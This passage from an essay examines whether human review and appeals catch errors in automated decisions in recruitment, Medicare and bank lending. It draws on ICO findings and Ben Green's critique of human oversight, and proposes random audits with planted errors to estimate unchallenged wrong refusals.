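A Medicare patient usually has a doctor who knows that the insurer has refused something, but rejected job applicants have nobody in that position, and employers hear little from the applicants they reject. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* is not an audit. It draws on conversations with more than 30 employers who volunteered, so its sample is not representative, and employers with something to hide were probably less likely to take part.

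According to the ICO's *Transparency and safeguards*, a chapter of the same report, employers almost always replied that rejected candidates rarely queried or contested a decision. The ICO could not explain why. Perhaps most candidates thought the rejections were fair, or didn't expect objecting to help. But some had little chance to object. One employer's privacy policy stated that screening "may be automated" and gave only very broad information about it. Another employer used a chatbot to interview candidates and software to reject them. This employer told candidates about their right to human intervention but had no way to handle a request.

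Only two employers offered a human review of a recruitment decision, and they saw it as a general way to settle disputes, because they didn't think their decisions were automated. The ICO's *Key findings* is more favourable, reporting that many employers had standard procedures for contesting decisions. The two chapters may cover different procedures, since an employer can have a complaints address for all candidates without having anyone who can reopen an automated rejection.

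In a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, the job candidates most likely to need a review receive the least scrutiny. Software marks candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager has been trained to review all the scores, but she concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. An able candidate whom the software wrongly marked red would be rejected at this stage, and no complaint would alert the employer to the mistake.

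The ICO examined how employers made decisions, not how the decisions turned out, so it can't estimate how many rejections were wrong. Few of the employers could have provided an estimate either, since many had not fully assessed whether their results were biased, although a few checked regularly. Dechert reports that the regulator expects monthly bias reviews. These are useful because they compare results for whole groups and don't depend on complaints, but they won't find errors spread evenly across groups.

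### Uneven practice and public concern

The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft economy-wide assessment of the likely costs and benefits of its new guidance, cites a government survey of organisations that use AI. In the survey, 84% said they check automated outputs, 67% said they check them significantly and 2% reported no oversight. These figures are self-reported. Most of the employers in the recruitment study also believed that humans made their decisions, but changed their view when the ICO looked at what those humans did.

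Nobody can be sure how common automated decisions are. In 2024, 1% of British businesses handling digital personal data reported making them, rising to 10% among large firms. The ICO infers that many systems keep some human involvement. Its recruitment findings suggest another explanation, that firms under-report automated decisions because they count token human involvement as real.

The assessment also cites a 2024 survey in which 91% of British adults were concerned that computers would increasingly make important decisions about them without human involvement. The survey does not show how often such decisions are wrong, since people may worry about systems that work well. But their concern gives organisations a reason to publish evidence about their mistakes.

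The ICO's economic argument helps to explain why so few do. When an automated decision is wrong, the person affected often bears the loss instead of the organisation. A bank seldom learns that it has refused a sound borrower, but it knows exactly how much it would spend on looking for such mistakes.

### Ben Green's case against relying on human oversight

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that governments should stop assuming that human checks make an algorithm safe to use. He surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents, mostly from Europe and North America. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. All rely on a person to catch the algorithm's errors or supply the judgement it lacks.

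Green argues that people can't reliably correct an algorithm's mistakes. They follow wrong advice and reject good advice, and explanations or training don't solve the problem. London police officers who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, so more people stayed in jail. The judges also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. The task is awkward because organisations usually adopt an algorithm on the basis that it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to correct it.

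If that is right, a requirement for human oversight gives false reassurance. Green's example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending, provided they kept their discretion. The court upheld the defendant's sentence partly because he would have received the same one without the score. Green objects that a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences. He thinks the court should have asked whether the software was good enough, instead of leaving the problem to individual judges.

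Human oversight also shifts blame, and would do so even if it worked. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigation, and the technology companies blamed the people who used their products. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Those who chose to buy and use it had much more control over the risk than the detective did. Elish describes the same pattern as a "moral crumple zone".

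Green wants an agency to justify each high-stakes system in writing before using it, with evidence from experiments that the proposed human check improves decisions. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the system. He would rule out some uses altogether, however accurate the software was, but he doesn't conclude that governments should ban every algorithm or remove humans.

Most of this concerns a person who judges a case when the algorithm produces its output. Green discusses later review more briefly and makes two objections. The first is that later review puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to request it, and that it may help them too slowly. The second is that it is unlikely to produce better decisions in most settings, because the reviewer will be just as bad at judging when to override the algorithm.

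### New facts and better odds

One reply to the second objection is that a person who appeals brings facts the algorithm never had. The judges and police officers in Green's examples were second-guessing a prediction. The reviewer in the loan case only has to notice that the woman cleared her card on 9 January and that the bank's data stop at 31 December. He doesn't have to predict repayment better than the scoring model does.

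Appeals also change the mix of cases a reviewer sees. In the example of the 10,000 refusals, 8% of all refusals were wrong, but 32% of the appealed ones were, because wrongly refused people had more reason to object. The same reviewer's reversals are therefore more likely to be justified on appeal. If he checked every refusal with the same skill, he would reverse 600 wrong refusals and 460 right ones, so only 57% of his reversals would be justified. Among the appeals, 120 of his 137 reversals are justified, or 88%. Checking every refusal would correct five times as many errors, but it would need about 50 reviewers.

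The Medicare figures are consistent with this reply but can't confirm it. Missing documents would plausibly explain why insurers reversed their decisions in four out of five appeals. But the insurers might also have been correcting refusals that were careless given the original evidence, or giving way because a dispute costs more than the treatment. To test the reply, an organisation would have to record whether each reversal depended on evidence that the system lacked. A bank could do this by adding one box to the reviewer's form.

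The evidence gives more support to Green's objection about the burden. Almost nine in ten Medicare denials went unchallenged, and the employers who spoke to the ICO rarely heard from the people they rejected. Review on request can therefore miss most of the people it is meant to help, even when the reviews are accurate.

### Whether organisations learn from reversals

Another reply to Green is that reversals can reveal faults in the system, which would let an organisation help people who never appealed. There is little sign that this happens by itself. Medicare Advantage insurers overturned more than eight in ten appealed denials in every year from 2019 to 2024. They denied 7.4% of requests in 2022, 6.4% in 2023 and 7.7% in 2024. If they had been steadily removing the causes of their reversals, either the overturn rate or the denial rate might have fallen. This doesn't prove that insurers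 learned nothing, because new faults may have replaced old ones and doctors may keep forgetting the same documents. But if the same missing document leads to a reversal every week, an insurer could ask for it on the form.

Neither reply answers Green's point about legitimacy. An organisation can use its appeals procedure to defend a system that it should never have bought, and even cite a low appeal rate as evidence that customers are content. Organisations should therefore keep review as a remedy for individuals and a source of information, but not count it as a reason for approving a system. Before buying the scoring software, the bank should have to show that the software is accurate enough without appeals.

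### Correcting cases that nobody appealed

To learn from reversals, the bank has to record why each one happened. The reviewer can choose among the causes in the scorecard example: the data were wrong, the software misapplied a rule, or the general pattern didn't fit this person. In the first two cases, the data team should look for other people affected by the same error.

Suppose a reviewer reverses a refusal because the software treated four-weekly wages as irregular. The product manager first has the rule fixed to prevent new errors. The data team then searches the month's 10,000 refusals and finds 130 applicants who lost 22 points for the same reason. It removes the deduction, reruns each application through the model version that refused it, and finds that 50 would have passed. Three of the 50 had already appealed and won. The bank writes to the other 47, explains the mistake and offers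 to reopen their applications. They don't have to ask for a review or prove anything about their wages.

If those 47 were among the 640 wrongly refused people who hadn't appealed, the bank would have raised the share of errors it corrected from 15% to about 21% without any more appeals. It should also use the audit trail to search earlier months, back to when the faulty rule came into use.

Finding other refusals caused by a stale card balance takes more work, because the bank's records don't show which balances are out of date. The data team can pick out refusals that depended on old figures from the same card company, ask the credit agency for newer figures and rerun those decisions. A reversal based on judgement, such as the one for the man in hospital, doesn't automatically apply to anyone else.

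The remedy depends on what the person lost. A platform can restore a wrongly suspended account at once. A lender should make an offer and check affordability again, because the applicant may have borrowed elsewhere. An employer may already have filled the job. The ICO describes a company that receives about 10,000 applications for 100 trainee places each year. If the company found a scoring fault after filling the places, it could invite wrongly rejected candidates straight to the next year's interviews.

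Managers may resist writing to people who were affected by an error but didn't complain, because each letter means admitting a mistake and may lead to claims for compensation. But under the Financial Conduct Authority's complaints guidance, British firms that find a recurring problem should consider customers who suffered from it and didn't complain. Delay can also be expensive. In May 2020, almost five years after the Robodebt scheme began, the Australian government announced that it would refund about 470,000 debts, whether or not people had disputed them.

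### Random audits and planted errors

The bank can search for similar cases only after somebody has found the first one. To find errors that no appeal has revealed, it has to examine refusals that nobody challenged. In the example, 9,500 refusals go unchallenged each month, and 640 of them are wrong, though the bank doesn't know it.

Experienced reviewers could audit a random sample of 300 refusals by deciding each case again. On average, about 20 of the refusals would be wrong. If the auditors are as accurate as the appeal reviewers, they would catch 15 of those 20 and wrongly mark 14 of the 280 correct refusals as errors. They would report 29 errors, or 9.7%, when the true rate is about 6.7%.

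Planted errors make it possible to correct the figure. The bank mixes files with known answers into the audit and learns from them that its auditors catch 75% of wrong refusals and mistakenly reject 5% of right ones. It can then use this formula:

true error rate = (reported error rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

In this example, the formula gives (9.7% − 5%) ÷ (75% − 5%), or about 6.7%. Applied to 9,500 refusals, that is roughly 630 errors, close to the actual 640. Reviewers reversed 27.4% of the appealed refusals, so by the same formula about 32% of them, or 160, were wrong, and reviewers caught three-quarters of those. The bank can now estimate that it corrected 120 of some 790 wrong refusals, or 15%, which it could not have worked out from the reversal rate alone.

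One month's audit gives only a rough estimate. With 29 reported errors in 300 files, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 250 to 1,160 wrong refusals a month, even if the bank knows its auditors' catch rate and false alarm rate exactly. After a year of monthly samples, it narrows to about 500 to 760 a month. At half an hour a file, the audit would take about 150 hours a month, a little more than one full-time job. A bank that can't spare the time could audit 100 files a month and wait longer for a useful figure. The bank should sample enough older applicants, or any other group it is worried about, to compare them with everyone else.

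An audit of the stored file also misses errors that only outside information would reveal. The auditor can see that the software misread four-weekly wages, but not that a customer has paid off her card, because only she has the statement that proves it. For part of the sample, the bank should therefore get a fresh credit file or phone the applicant and ask what it got wrong. Planted errors measure only how well auditors find the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant.

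Green also recommends that, after adopting an algorithm, agencies keep monitoring how people respond to it, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities. Likewise, if the bank's audit keeps finding more than 600 unchallenged wrong refusals a month, the bank should repair the model or stop using it to refuse people. Better appeal reviewers would not help much, because only 40 of the wrongly refused applicants appealed and lost.
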